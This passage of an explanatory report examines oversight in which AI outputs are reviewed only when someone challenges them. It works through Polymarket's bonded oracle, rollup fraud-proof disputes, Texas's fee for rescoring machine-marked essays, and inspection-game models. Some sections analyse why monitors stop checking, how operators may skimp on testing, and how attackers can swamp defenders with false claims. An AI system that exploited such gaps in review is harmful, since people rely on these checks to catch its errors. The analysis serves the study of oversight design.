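# Who Has an Incentive to Challenge AI Outputs When Review Happens Only on Challenge

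## What does it mean to review an AI output only when someone challenges it?

Under challenge-triggered review, a reviewer examines an output only if someone objects to it, and otherwise the output stands. Prediction markets settle bets this way, and social media platforms and health insurers use much the same rule for removed posts and denied claims. AI systems can issue such decisions far faster than people can read them, so the rule largely determines which of their errors people review.

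The challenger is anyone who objects to an output, whether the affected person, a rival, a paid checker or another AI system. The adjudicator is the person, body, vote or program that decides whether the challenge succeeds. The challenge window is the period for objecting before the output becomes final. Some systems also require a bond, which is money that a proposer or challenger deposits and loses if the adjudicator rules against them.

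### One answer, from proposal to payout

Polymarket is a prediction market where traders buy tokens on the outcome of an event. Afterwards, each token for the winning outcome redeems for $1 and the rest become worthless. To determine which outcome won, Polymarket uses an optimistic oracle, a blockchain service that accepts an answer backed by a bond as true unless someone disputes it in time. The oracle belongs to a protocol called UMA, whose *FAQs* allow bots to propose answers. In 2025 UMA described its own AI agent, the Optimistic Truth Bot, which gathers evidence on Polymarket questions and works out how they should resolve. When UMA first announced it, the bot ran alongside human proposers and published its answers on X without submitting them to the oracle.

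Suppose an agent of this kind submits the wrong result for a baseball game. Under the rules in *Resolution*, Polymarket's documentation page on settling markets, the agent's operator posts a bond, typically $750, and a two-hour challenge window opens. If nobody disputes the answer, the market resolves on it, trading stops, and people who bet on the losing team collect the money. Anyone who spots the error can dispute it by posting a matching bond. The first dispute opens a new round of proposals. If somebody disputes the second answer too, the question goes to holders of UMA's token, who vote over about 48 hours after a debate period of 24 to 48 hours. A challenger who wins the vote gets the bond back plus half of the proposer's, typically $375, and one who loses forfeits the bond. A disputed market takes four to six days to settle.

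Markets sometimes settle wrongly. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, part of an unofficial handbook, discusses a market on the Astros and the Dodgers that resolved to the wrong result. It calls the process efficient "assuming someone is available to dispute any incorrect proposals."

When review happens only on challenge, several things must go right for an error to be corrected. Someone has to see the answer before the challenge window closes and know enough to recognise it as wrong. That person needs the right to object, the $750 required to do so, and a reason to risk it. The adjudicator then has to rule correctly, which takes access to the facts and, ideally, no stake in the result. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some token holders ruling on Polymarket disputes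 also held positions in the same markets. Finally, the remedy has to repair the harm. A corrected market pays the right traders in full, but an insurer that reverses a denial after six months may be too late to help the patient.

The system corrects an error only if all these conditions are met, so their rates multiply. Suppose people notice 60% of errors and challenge half of those in time, and the adjudicator gets 80% of those challenges right. The system then corrects 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24% of its errors. A perfect adjudicator would raise that only to 30%, because the other 70% of errors are never challenged in time.

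### Why designers choose it

An operator could review every output, or audit a random sample whether or not anyone objected. Waiting for challenges is attractive because the amount of review work depends on the number of disputes rather than the number of outputs. UMA reports that its oracle settles 99.8% of requests without escalating them to a vote.

Suppose a system issues 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and reviewing each one costs $20.

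- Reviewing everything costs $2 million and, if the reviewer is reliable, catches all 1,000 errors.
- A random audit of 2% costs $40,000 and catches about 20 errors. It also gives the operator an estimate of how many remain.
- With challenges at UMA's rate of 0.2%, the reviewer sees 200 outputs. Contested cases are harder, so suppose each costs ten times as much to decide. The bill is again $40,000, and if every challenge is well founded the system corrects 200 errors.

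In this example, challenges can therefore correct ten times as many errors as the audit for the same money, because challengers know where to look. But at least 800 errors remain uncorrected, and the operator learns nothing about them. Part of the saving also comes from shifting work to challengers, because the operator doesn't pay for the hours they spend reading outputs and preparing objections.

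A second argument for the design is that the threat of a challenge may improve outputs nobody challenges. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, makes this argument about courts. A judge who can foresee which decisions would provoke an appeal has reason to avoid them, and to that extent the appeals process improves decisions without any appeal being held. For an AI system, the threat has to work through whoever builds or runs it. An operator that loses $750 for each bad answer has a reason to fix the agent. It is less clear that an operator has such a reason if it only has to restore a post when it loses an appeal.

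Public bodies mostly adopted review on challenge long ago. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) observes that oversight of officials is rarely random, and that agencies tend to wait for signs of error, often from the people the officials serve. By contrast, *Auditing Executive Discretion*, a law article, proposes examining samples of official decisions, partly because courts defer so heavily on some kinds of decision that officials can leave mistakes uncorrected.

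### Three families

Bonded systems require both sides to put up money. Besides oracles, they include optimistic rollups, which compute blockchain transactions elsewhere and accept the result unless someone proves it wrong in time. The challenge window commonly runs from 15 minutes to two days on UMA and is typically 6.4 days on Arbitrum, a large rollup. The two systems also settle disputes differently. A rollup's transactions have exactly one correct result, which anyone can recompute. Arbitrum's *BoLD*, the documentation of its dispute protocol, states that anyone who knows that result can challenge a false claim within the window and win. An oracle question about a news event has no such proof, so UMA relies on a vote in which at least 65% of the staked tokens must back one answer. Anyone may challenge a result in either system, although UMA lets Polymarket restrict who may propose answers.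 The hope is that one honest checker is enough. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that hope for rollups and then argues that all three of the leading open dispute protocols have weaknesses.

Usually only the person affected by a decision can appeal it, even if others notice the error. The challenger typically posts no bond but spends time and effort. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can contest a platform's decision to remove their content or suspend their account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also take disputes to out-of-court bodies, but far fewer do. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800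 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The Commission's totals do not separate decisions made by software from those made by staff.

Flagging means that a user or a monitor raises a doubt about an output and someone else reviews it. For example, a reader presses a "report" button under a chatbot's answer, or a second program scores each output and sends the suspicious ones to a human. Escalation means passing an output from a cheap check to a more expensive reviewer like this. Unlike someone who appeals, a person who flags an output may have no stake in the outcome and may never learn what it was. An automated monitor has no stake and flags what its owner sets it to flag, so the incentive that matters is that of the owner, who pays for each human review.

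### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists debated this design well before anyone applied it to software. They were trying to explain why the US Congress appeared to put little effort into watching the agencies it had created. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrol" oversight from "fire alarm" oversight. In the first, Congress looks for violations itself, while in the second it relies on individuals, interest groups, whistleblowers and the press to tell it when an agency has gone wrong.

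Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, sets out the argument that Congress may still control agencies while doing little monitoring of its own, because affected groups will report misbehaviour and the prospect of a report deters some of it. Congress can also make it easier for particular groups to reach an agency, and so choose whose complaints it will hear. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, stress that relying on outsiders is more efficient for Congress than monitoring agencies itself, so a passive Congress is not necessarily negligent.

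Review on challenge works only if the people harmed can notice the harm and complain about it. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, argue that fire-alarm oversight, which relies on such complaints, fails for intelligence agencies because secrecy leaves few outsiders who could raise an alarm. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, told them that intelligence was "a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who follow the rest of the federal government.

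Weak outside scrutiny, as well as secrecy, can keep decisions from being challenged. In *Further from the People?*, Seifter (2018) finds that US state agencies are on the whole less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking local press follow them less closely. She considers this an important contributing factor in several regulatory failures, including unsafe drinking water in Flint, Michigan. Her case evidence cannot show how much better the agencies would have done under closer scrutiny, but the mechanism is plausible and applies fairly directly to AI. A job applicant who never learns that a program rejected the application is no better able to complain than a citizen facing a secret agency.

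Even where people can see the decision, they complain selectively. Cameron and Gordon compare officials' clients to students, who protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low and keep quiet when the mark is too high. Similarly, when an AI system wrongly approves a claim, the claimant has every reason to accept the mistake. Prendergast (2003) argues in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that officials whose overseers rely on complaints have an incentive to give clients what they want, whether or not the clients should have it. In his model, the organisation may then do best to ignore some legitimate complaints or tilt its oversight against the complainants, which makes complaints a weaker check on errors. Cameron and Gordon also describe the opposite problem, in which someone with extreme preferences complains so often that the overseer stops listening.

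An overseer therefore needs some way to tell which alarms to believe. Bawn discusses a model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins in which a report can be credible because making it was costly, because the reporter faces a penalty for lying, or because the reporter is known to want what the overseer wants. A bond meets the first two conditions, since the challenger ties up money to object and loses it if the objection fails.

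### Letting the wronged select themselves

The economist Steven Shavell makes a precise case for review on challenge in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), though his subject is the courts. He starts from the fact that litigants often know something about whether the court got their case wrong. An appeals process uses that knowledge at little expense, because the higher court hears only the cases that losers bring to it. On his account, this is also why the disappointed litigant, not the higher court, has the right to start an appeal.

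The argument works only if people with bad cases do not appeal. Shavell (1996) gives the condition for this in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*. Litigants can expect to gain more from an appeal if the first court made an error than if it did not. If the cost of appealing lies between these two expected gains, wronged litigants appeal and the others do not. The state can add a fee if the cost is too low to deter the others, or pay a subsidy if it is too high even for wronged litigants.

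Suppose $1,000 is at stake, and an appeal succeeds 80% of the time after a real error and 10% of the time otherwise. The expected return from appealing is then $800 after a real error (*Rc*) and $100 otherwise (*Rn*). If appealing costs $50, everyone who loses appeals. Adding a $200 fee raises the cost to $250, so only people harmed by a real error appeal. If appealing costs $900, nobody appeals, but a $400 subsidy lowers the cost to $500, which makes an appeal worthwhile for people harmed by a real error.

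This result is somewhat fragile because it depends on the amount at stake. A $250 appeal cost sorts litigants well when $1,000 is at stake, but it deters everyone with $100 at stake, since even a wronged litigant can then expect only $80 from an appeal. With $10,000 at stake it deters nobody, because even an appeal without merit has an expected value of $1,000. Litigants may also misjudge whether an error occurred. Shavell's original article addresses both complications. Flat bonds also fail to adjust for the stakes. Polymarket's bond is typically $750 whether a trader has $50 or $50,000 in the market.

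Shavell was answering a comment by Edward Schwartz, who objected to the assumption that appeal judges draw no inference from the appeal itself. If only wronged litigants appeal, the appeal itself proves the error, and a judge could reverse without reading the file. Shavell replied that judges do not reason this way and that it would look improper if they did. This restraint matters because if reversal were automatic, everyone who lost would appeal, and an appeal would no longer prove an error. A human or automated adjudicator of AI outputs needs the same restraint for challenges to remain informative.

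Shavell could assume there would be a challenger because a lawsuit has a loser, who knows about the decision and has something to gain from reversing it. With an AI output, there may be no such person. An error may benefit the only person who sees it, or it may cost thousands of people a few cents each. So for any system that reviews outputs only on challenge, we have to ask who would challenge them and what they would gain.

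## When is a challenge worth its cost to the person who could make it?

A person who might object to an AI output must first decide whether to examine it closely enough to learn if it is wrong and then, if it is, whether to challenge it. Many errors go unchallenged because people don't check, since they would have to spend time or money checking before they know whether there is anything to find.

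### The decision in two steps

A successful challenge gives the challenger back what the error cost them, and sometimes a reward as well. A failed one costs them the bond, if the system requires one, and filing takes time or money either way. Checking pays if the average profit from challenging an error, multiplied by the chance that there is an error, exceeds the cost of the check:

*e* × [*q*(*G* + *R*) − (1 − *q*)*B* − *d*] > *k*

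- *e* is the error rate, or the chance that this output is wrong.
- *q* is the chance that a challenge to a real error succeeds.
- *G* is the challenger's own stake, meaning what they get back if the adjudicator corrects the error.
- *R* is the reward that the system pays to a successful challenger.
- *B* is the bond, which the challenger loses if the challenge fails.
- *d* is the cost of filing, such as collecting evidence and filling in forms.
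- *k* is the cost of checking the output in the first place.

The term in square brackets is the average value of challenging a real error. If it is negative, nobody gains on average by challenging even an error they know about, so nobody has a reason to look for errors.

*G*, what a person gains if the error is corrected, varies most from person to person. It is $400 for a customer whom a billing program overcharged by $400, zero for a stranger who notices the error, and negative for someone who benefits from it. A system that pays no reward therefore depends entirely on challenges from people with a positive *G*.

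The formula simplifies by assuming that a check always reveals the truth, that nobody else will challenge if this person stays silent, and that people care only about average gains. It also treats the error rate as fixed, although an operator who expects people to check may make fewer mistakes.

### Rational apathy

Suppose a company's AI system bills 10,000 customers and overcharges 2% of them by $400 each. Checking a bill properly takes $20 worth of a customer's time, and disputing it takes another $60 worth. The company refunds 80% of customers who dispute a real overcharge. Customers post no bond to dispute a bill and receive no reward beyond the refund.

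A customer who knows about an overcharge expects to gain 0.8 × $400 − $60 = $260 by disputing it. Without that knowledge, the customer must first spend $20 checking the bill, with a 2% chance of finding an overcharge. The expected gain from checking is 0.02 × $260 = $5.20, so the customer loses $14.80 on average. Checking would be worthwhile only if more than 7.7% of bills were wrong ($20 ÷ $260). If all 10,000 customers reason this way, 200 overcharges totaling $80,000 go unchallenged.

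Economists who study law call this rational apathy. *New trends in financing civil litigation in Europe* applies the term to victims who do not pursue a claim because it would cost more than they expect to recover. It credits the concept to Downs (1957). The customers in the billing example stop earlier, before they learn whether they have a claim, and any of them would dispute an overcharge they knew about. With the same costs, a customer would ignore a known overcharge only if it were below $75, because a dispute costs $60 and an 80% chance of recovering $75 is worth $60.

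If the company made disputes free, checking would still pay only above an error rate of 6.25%. If it also granted every justified dispute, that threshold would fall to 5%, still more than double the actual rate. Reducing the cost of a check from $20 to $5, perhaps by sending a clearer bill, would make checking worthwhile without any change to the disputes process. Improving an appeals procedure may therefore do little for people who never learn that they have grounds to appeal.

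Not every customer should check, because if all 10,000 did, they would spend time worth $200,000 looking for $80,000 of overcharges. A consumer group that could check the whole batch for less than $52,000 (200 × $260) would create a net gain, but it would need a way to collect that money from the people it helped.

In practice, customers also have hints. Someone whose bill has suddenly doubled might put the chance of an error at 10%, which makes the check worth $26 and so worth doing. Customers will therefore tend to find the errors that look odd. If an AI system's mistakes look like its ordinary answers, more of them will go unnoticed at the same error rate.

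### How sure a bonded challenger has to be

Once someone has checked an output, the cost of the check is gone whatever they do next, so *k* drops out of the decision. A challenge then pays if

*q* > (*B* + *d*) ÷ (*R* + *G* + *B*)

At this point the challenger may still be unsure that the output is wrong, so *q* is now the chance of winning, allowing for doubt about both the output and the adjudicator.

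The threshold for a worthwhile challenge depends on how the system divides the loser's bond. On Polymarket, where both sides post equal bonds, the winner receives half of the loser's. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, its current instructions for developers, gives the same split for version 3 of the oracle, with UMA keeping the other half.

The reward is therefore half the bond. For a challenger with no stake in the outcome and no filing cost, a challenge breaks even when the chance of winning is *B* ÷ (0.5*B* + *B*), which is two thirds whatever the size of the bond. A challenger who is 60% sure of winning loses money on average with a $75 bond, and more with a $7,500 one.

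Under version 2 of the oracle, a challenger needs a somewhat higher chance of winning for a challenge to be worthwhile, because the winner receives half of what remains of the bond after a fixed fee is subtracted. If the fee were $250 of a $750 bond, the reward would be $250 and a challenger would need a 75% chance of winning to break even.

UMA withholds half of the loser's bond from the winner to deter dishonest proposers from disputing their own answers. If the winner received the whole bond, a proposer who expected a challenge could dispute their own answer first, win, and recover both bonds. Under the current split, doing so costs them half a bond, or $375 on a $750 bond. But the split also means that people who are between 50% and 67% sure of winning don't challenge, though they would if the winner received everything.

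A challenger can be fairly sure that an answer is wrong and still have less than the required two-thirds chance of winning. Suppose voters decide 80% of disputes correctly. A challenger who is 80% sure wins if the answer is wrong and the voters decide correctly (0.8 × 0.8), or if the answer is right and the voters decide incorrectly (0.2 × 0.2). The total chance of winning is 68%, just above two thirds. A challenger who is 75% sure has only a 65% chance and should not challenge.

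Voters sometimes reject a challenge that the public evidence supports. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket market, with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. Someone proposed "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed, and someone else challenged it, but voters still settled the market as "Yes". Under rules like these, a challenger can be right and still lose the whole bond.

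### What a check costs

Liu and colleagues designed a voting system for disputed markets. To work out how much it would have to pay voters, they needed to know what it costs to verify an answer. Voting records don't include this, so they assumed three average costs: $0.20 for a check by an AI agent that searches the web, and $1 and $4 for about five and twenty minutes of human work at $12 an hour. Individual voters' costs range from a quarter of the average to four times the average.

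These figures are assumptions about voters, not measurements, and the model leaves out challengers. They are still a reasonable guide for challengers, since both groups have to read a market's rules and compare them with the evidence, but they are probably too low. A challenger also has to watch for new answers and find the bad ones within two hours, while a voter receives a question that somebody has already disputed.

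With Polymarket's usual $750 bond, a stranger who is practically certain to win earns $375 for each error found. Checking answers at $1 each breaks even if 0.27% of them are wrong, and at $4 each if 1.07% are. The table also gives the break-even error rates for less certain challengers.

| Chance of winning a challenge to a real error | $0.20 check | $1 check | $4 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05% | 0.27% | 1.07% |
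| 90% | 0.08% | 0.38% | 1.52% |
| 80% | 0.13% | 0.67% | 2.67% |
| 70% | 0.53% | 2.67% | 10.67% |

Cheap checks and a reliable adjudicator both make a large difference to what a challenge is worth. When the chance of winning falls from 100% to 80%, the average profit from a challenge falls from $375 to $150, because the challenger wins less often and sometimes forfeits $750. At 70%, the average profit is only $37.50. If rulings are unpredictable, people may therefore stop checking even when it costs them very little.

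A cheap check also has to be accurate, especially when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, and an AI check flags all of them but also 1% of the correct answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 100 wrong and 99 correct. Someone who disputed every flagged answer would win only about half the time, even if the adjudicator made no mistakes, and would lose nearly $190 per dispute on average. To win two thirds of disputes, they would need a check that flagged no more than about 0.5% of correct answers.

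This problem is easy to avoid if a person can take a second look at the flagged answers. Spending $4 on each of the 199 flagged answers adds about 8 cents to the cost of each of the 10,000, for a total of 28 cents. If the second look removes the false alarms, the return is $3.75 per answer (1% of $375). On these assumptions, combining a cheap AI check with a careful human one makes looking for errors quite profitable.

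### What a larger bond changes

With equal bonds and the half-share rule, a larger bond raises the challenger's reward for each error found. A $7,500 bond gives a reward of $3,750, so a check that costs $4 breaks even at an error rate of about 0.11% instead of 1.07%. The proposer also has more to lose from a wrong answer.

A larger bond also raises the threshold for people with a financial stake in the outcome. The next table shows the chance of winning a challenger needs if there is no filing cost and the reward is half the bond.

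| Challenger's own stake | $75 bond | $750 bond | $7,500 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| $50 | 46% | 64% | 66% |
| $400 | 15% | 49% | 64% |
| $5,000 | 1% | 12% | 46% |

With a $750 bond, a trader with $5,000 at stake gains on average by disputing an answer, even with a 12% chance of winning. Most disputes with such low odds are wrong, and each one ties up a market and takes up voters' time. A $7,500 bond discourages most of them. In small markets, the same bond does little to improve the quality of disputes, and a trader with $50 at stake must post 150 times that amount.

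Not everyone can afford to post a bond. UMA recommends higher bonds where an answer could move large sums, but warns that a very high bond can be difficult for challengers to post. Even people who can afford the bond may reasonably refuse the risk. A common way to model caution about money is to assume that people value each doubling of their savings equally. On that assumption, someone with $10,000 saved would need a 68% chance of winning to risk a $750 bond, close to the usual two thirds. Someone with $1,000 would need 81%, and someone with $500 could not challenge at all. The bond may well exclude the person who knows best that an answer is wrong.

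Designers can reduce the problem by matching the bond to the stakes. OpenZeppelin, a blockchain software auditor, describes a managed version of UMA's oracle that connects to Polymarket's newer contracts and allows a different bond for each request, so a small market could have a small bond. Someone still has to choose the amount, and the right amount depends on who is likely to challenge and how much money they have.

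Traders can also pool their money to post a bond. If 100 traders who would each lose $50 share a single $750 bond, each contributes $7.50. Together they have $5,000 at stake, so the chance of winning they need to break even falls from 64% to 12%. But someone has to organise them before the challenge window closes, and each trader does best if the other 99 pay. Pooling also makes bad challenges more attractive, because 100 traders who lost fairly need only the same 12% chance of winning.

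### Defending against many false claims

So far each challenger has faced one wrong answer. In an optimistic rollup, an attacker can post many false claims about the result of the same computation, each with its own bond, and honest participants have to answer them before time runs out. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, by a developer at the rollup company Cartesi, stresses that an attacker who gets a false result accepted may be able to take everything users have deposited in the rollup, while a defender who prevents this receives none of that money.

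The defender can recover costs from the attacker's forfeited bonds, but only after winning. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, a post on Arbitrum's research forum, calculates how much money the defender needs in the meantime under BoLD, Arbitrum's dispute protocol. Let *T* be the attacker's budget and *P* the cost of answering one false claim. With a bond of *B*, the attacker can post *T* ÷ *B* claims, so the defender needs at most

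(*T* ÷ *B*) × *P* + *B*

The first term is the cost of answering all the claims, and the second is the defender's own bond. A small bond lets the attacker post many claims, but a large one is expensive for the defender too. The total is lowest when *B* = √(*TP*), where it equals 2√(*TP*). If the attacker has 100 times as much money, the defender therefore needs only 10 times as much.

Shoup assumes an attacker's budget of 3 million ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and a cost of 1.3 ETH per claim. This gives a bond of about 2,000 ETH and a total of about 4,000 ETH for the defender. At his exchange rate of $2,000 per ETH, the defender needs about $8 million to resist an attacker with $6 billion. Even so, few people have $8 million available for a dispute, even one they are certain to win.

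Dave, a protocol from Cartesi, lowers this barrier by running disputes as a tournament. It matches rival claims in pairs and eliminates half of them in each round, so a defender fights one opponent at a time. The cost of defence grows with the logarithm of the attacker's budget, far more slowly than the square root. Dave's suggested bond is only 3 ETH, or $6,000.

The tournament takes longer, however. Shoup calculates that a single false claim delays the result by 1.75 days, and that eight extend the usual 7 days to 12. In the version of BoLD he analyses, an attacker does not cause a comparable delay just by posting claims. He argues that 3 ETH is too low a price for that much disruption. If users were trying to withdraw 1 million ETH at once, a delay of 1.75 days would cost them about 200 ETH in interest at 5% a year.

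When a reader of the post asked about more ordinary conditions, Shoup estimated that the delay would cost about 1.4 ETH for average withdrawals, less than the 3 ETH bond, and 24 ETH for an attack timed to hit one withdrawal of 100,000 ETH. The right bond therefore depends heavily on whether the designer is preparing for normal conditions or a panic, and Shoup admits that this is "murky territory".

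*Fraud Proofs Are Broken* is much harsher about BoLD. Its example assumes that answering a claim costs $1,000 and that the defender should have a tenfold advantage over the attacker. The version of BoLD it discusses splits a dispute into three levels, each with a larger bond than the one below, so the top bond comes to $1 million. Against an attacker willing to lose $1 billion, the defender would still need $100 million. The post predates the full BoLD paper, and Shoup's lower figures are for a version with a single level, so the two calculations don't really contradict each other. Each also comes from the forum or the staff of a rival project, so their assumptions seem to deserve some caution.

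Both projects let honest people share the work. In Dave's design, a claim commits its author to every step of the computation as well as the final result, so nobody can post the correct claim and then lose on purpose by giving a false answer halfway through. Anyone can therefore help defend the correct claim, and the whole team needs only one bond. Attackers can also combine their money, using blockchain programs that don't require them to trust one another.

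Shoup also proposes two ways to keep bonds small. One is to raise the bond as claims accumulate, from *P* for the first claim to 2*P* for the second and so on. When nobody is attacking, the bond is about 1.3 ETH instead of 2,000. During an attack, the defender needs somewhat more than before, around 5,600 ETH by Shoup's figures.

The defender can also prove the result. Software can produce a short mathematical proof that a computation is correct, and the blockchain can verify it cheaply. Shoup estimates that such a proof would cost at most 0.8 ETH for an hour of Arbitrum's transactions. Once an attacker has posted about ten false claims, publishing this proof is cheaper for the defender than continuing to answer them. The defender's total cost then stays below 1.8 ETH however many claims arrive, and a bond of 0.16 ETH is enough. Most oracle questions can't be settled by such a proof, and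 neither can disputes about the mark for an essay.

### A $50 fee on machine-scored essays

Texas charges a fee, much like a bond, to challenge the output of a scoring program. In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency began using an automated engine to score written answers on its STAAR school tests. The engine imitates the scores people gave to thousands of earlier answers, and state officials distinguish it from generative AI such as ChatGPT. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that humans review a quarter of the scores.

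A Texas school district that thinks a score is too low can ask for a human to mark the answer again. According to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, the district pays $50 if the score does not improve and nothing if it does. The state never lowers a score on review, so a district can lose only the fee. San Antonio Report links the fee to a wish to keep districts from sending every test back, and agency officials told the outlet that the fee existed for years before automated scoring.

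In the formula, *B* is $50, *R* is zero, and *G* is the value of a higher score to whoever makes the request. Ignoring staff time, a request pays if its chance of success exceeds 50 ÷ (*G* + 50). If a higher score is worth $200 to the district, that chance must exceed 20%.

Districts requested 2,758 rescores of reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The fee did not change, so something else must explain the growth. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability told Menchaca that superintendents had learned from one another and from the press that they could and should request rescores.

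In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, or about 21% of those that districts sent in. Requests had tripled since 2025 but corrections had only doubled, so the extra requests succeeded less often, roughly 16% of the time. If the state charged for every unsuccessful request, districts paid about $2.6 million in 2026, or around $190 for each score that rose, which many of them evidently thought worthwhile.

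Some challengers got better value. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025 and that 35% received higher scores, including 85% of its roughly 450 third-grade tests. One Dallas high school submitted 59 tests, of which 22 received higher scores, and seven of those students went from failing to passing. At $50 for each of the 37 tests whose scores did not rise, that cost $1,850, or about $264 per additional pass. One of the seven students no longer had to give up the basketball team's practice period for a remedial class.

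These figures are weaker evidence about the scoring engine than they appear. Of the scores that the state raised in 2026, 58% came from computers and 42% from humans, although humans score only about a quarter of the answers. The disproportionate share from humans does not show that the engine is more accurate than people, because the state may send harder answers to humans, and districts choose which tests to submit. A Texas court also pointed out in 2025 that a changed score shows that two graders disagreed but does not establish which was right.

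Parents as well as districts may request a rescore, but the principal of the Dallas school doubted that many of his students' families, mostly low-income, would risk $50. A family with one test and a one-in-three chance of success will probably lose its money. A district that sends in 5,000 tests can predict its bill fairly well, and it has its own reason to pay, because the state grades schools and districts on these results. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) summarises Dallas's estimate that rescoring helped raise the ratings of five campuses in 2026, four of them from C to B.

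The same incentive affects which tests districts send. More than 250 districts and charter networks made requests in 2026, but North East ISD reviewed its students' scores and made none, because it concluded that rescoring would not help its scores or ratings. The Texas Education Agency (2026) now has essays rescored automatically when a student is within one point of the next performance level. One district responded by submitting the tests of students who were two points away. These choices make sense for a district, because an extra point helps it most when a student is near a boundary. If the engine scores an essay too low and the student is in the middle of a performance level, there is no automatic rescore, and the district probably has little to gain by risking $50.

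## Why do checkers stop checking, even when there are many of them?

Checking is worth less when the proposer is probably honest or somebody else will probably check. This leads to the verifier's dilemma, in which checking isn't worth the effort when errors are rare, but errors get through if nobody checks. Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, trace the term to a 2015 paper in which Loi Luu and colleagues showed that attackers could either waste the computing power of miners, who verify blockchain transactions, or lead them to accept wrong results.

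### One proposer and one checker

*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) models the dilemma as a game between two players. The proposer submits a true or false claim, and the checker decides whether to check it without knowing which it is. Economists call this an inspection game, and a taxpayer and a tax inspector play a similar one. The outcome depends on four amounts.

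- *C* is the cost of checking one claim.
- *R* is the proposer's deposit. A proposer who is caught loses it to the checker.
- *L* is what the checker loses if a false claim gets through, such as money staked in the system.
- *U* is what the proposer gains if a false claim gets through. In a rollup, this could be everything that users have deposited.

| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker *R* − *C*, proposer −*R* | Checker −*C*, proposer 0 |
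| Checker does not check | Checker −*L*, proposer *U* | Checker 0, proposer 0 |

Neither player can settle on one choice. If the checker always checked, the proposer would lose the deposit on every false claim, and so would be honest. The checker would then be paying to find nothing and would stop, which would tempt the proposer to cheat again. In the game's equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing behaviour, both choose at random.

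Each player's rate has to leave the other with nothing to choose between the two options. If the proposer cheats with probability *π*, checking returns *πR* − *C* on average and not checking returns −*πL*. These are equal when *π* = *C* ÷ (*R* + *L*). If the checker checks with probability *α*, a false claim returns (1 − *α*)*U* − *αR* and a true one returns zero, which makes *α* = *U* ÷ (*R* + *U*). A false claim passes when the proposer cheats and the checker doesn't look. The chance of that is

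*CR* ÷ [(*R* + *L*)(*R* + *U*)]

Mamageishvili and Felten suggest an example in which a check costs $1, the deposit is $1 million, the checker has $100,000 at stake and the proposer could steal $1 billion. The proposer then cheats on about nine claims in 10 million, the checker examines 99.9% of claims, and about 0.9 claims in a billion are false and still pass. At one claim an hour, roughly Arbitrum's rate, a false claim would pass about once every 126,000 years.

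A larger deposit leads to less checking, even though it raises the checker's reward. With a $10 million deposit, the checker skips 1% of claims instead of 0.1%, because the heavier penalty deters the proposer with fewer checks. The proposer also cheats less, only about once in 10 million claims. The two changes nearly cancel, but false claims get through slightly more often than before. In this model, a larger deposit raises the failure rate until *R* reaches √(*UL*), which is $10 million here, and lowers it after that. Below that point, a larger deposit still helps by reducing the number of false claims, each of which delays the system even if the checker catches it.

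### Cheating and honest error

All this assumes a proposer who reacts to the checker. An AI system that makes honest mistakes does not make fewer of them because the deposit has gone up, or more because nobody is looking. Its error rate, *e*, stays the same whatever the checker does. Checking then returns *eR* − *C* and not checking returns −*eL*, so the checker checks only if

*e* > *C* ÷ (*R* + *L*)

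In the cheating game, this ratio was the rate at which the proposer chose to cheat. When errors are honest, the ratio is a threshold, and an AI system's error rate can easily fall below it.

Suppose a check costs $5 and always reveals the truth, and *R* and *L* add up to $500, so the threshold is 1%. A model that is wrong 2% of the time makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs. Checking pays, so the checker examines every output and no errors get through. The developer then releases a model that is wrong only 0.9% of the time. A check is now worth $4.50 on average, less than the $5 it costs, so the checker stops. All 90 errors now reach users, even though the new model makes fewer than half as many errors as the old one.

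The better model may still be an improvement overall. It saves the $50,000 that 10,000 checks would have cost, so users and checkers together are worse off only if each error does more than about $556 of damage. If an error does $500 of damage, the same amount the checker stands to gain or lose, it makes sense to stop checking. Stopping is dangerous when an error does far more damage than the checker has at stake, for example when the reward for finding a medical error is $500.

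When errors are honest, a larger reward leads to more checking. Raising the checker's stake and reward from $500 to $600 lowers the threshold error rate to 0.83%, and checkers resume checking the better model. But the reward has to keep growing as the model improves. At an error rate of 0.01%, it would have to be $50,000 to make a $5 check worthwhile.

Real checkers have different costs and can only estimate the error rate, so checking would probably decline gradually as a model improved. Even if the model doesn't respond to incentives, the company that runs it does. If the company can save money by testing less, it is in much the same position as the cheating proposer, and fewer checks give it more reason to skimp on testing. Mamageishvili and Felten note that a system's designer could keep the checker at work by deliberately submitting false claims more often than the threshold rate, although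 no profit-seeking proposer would do so.

### Challenging without checking

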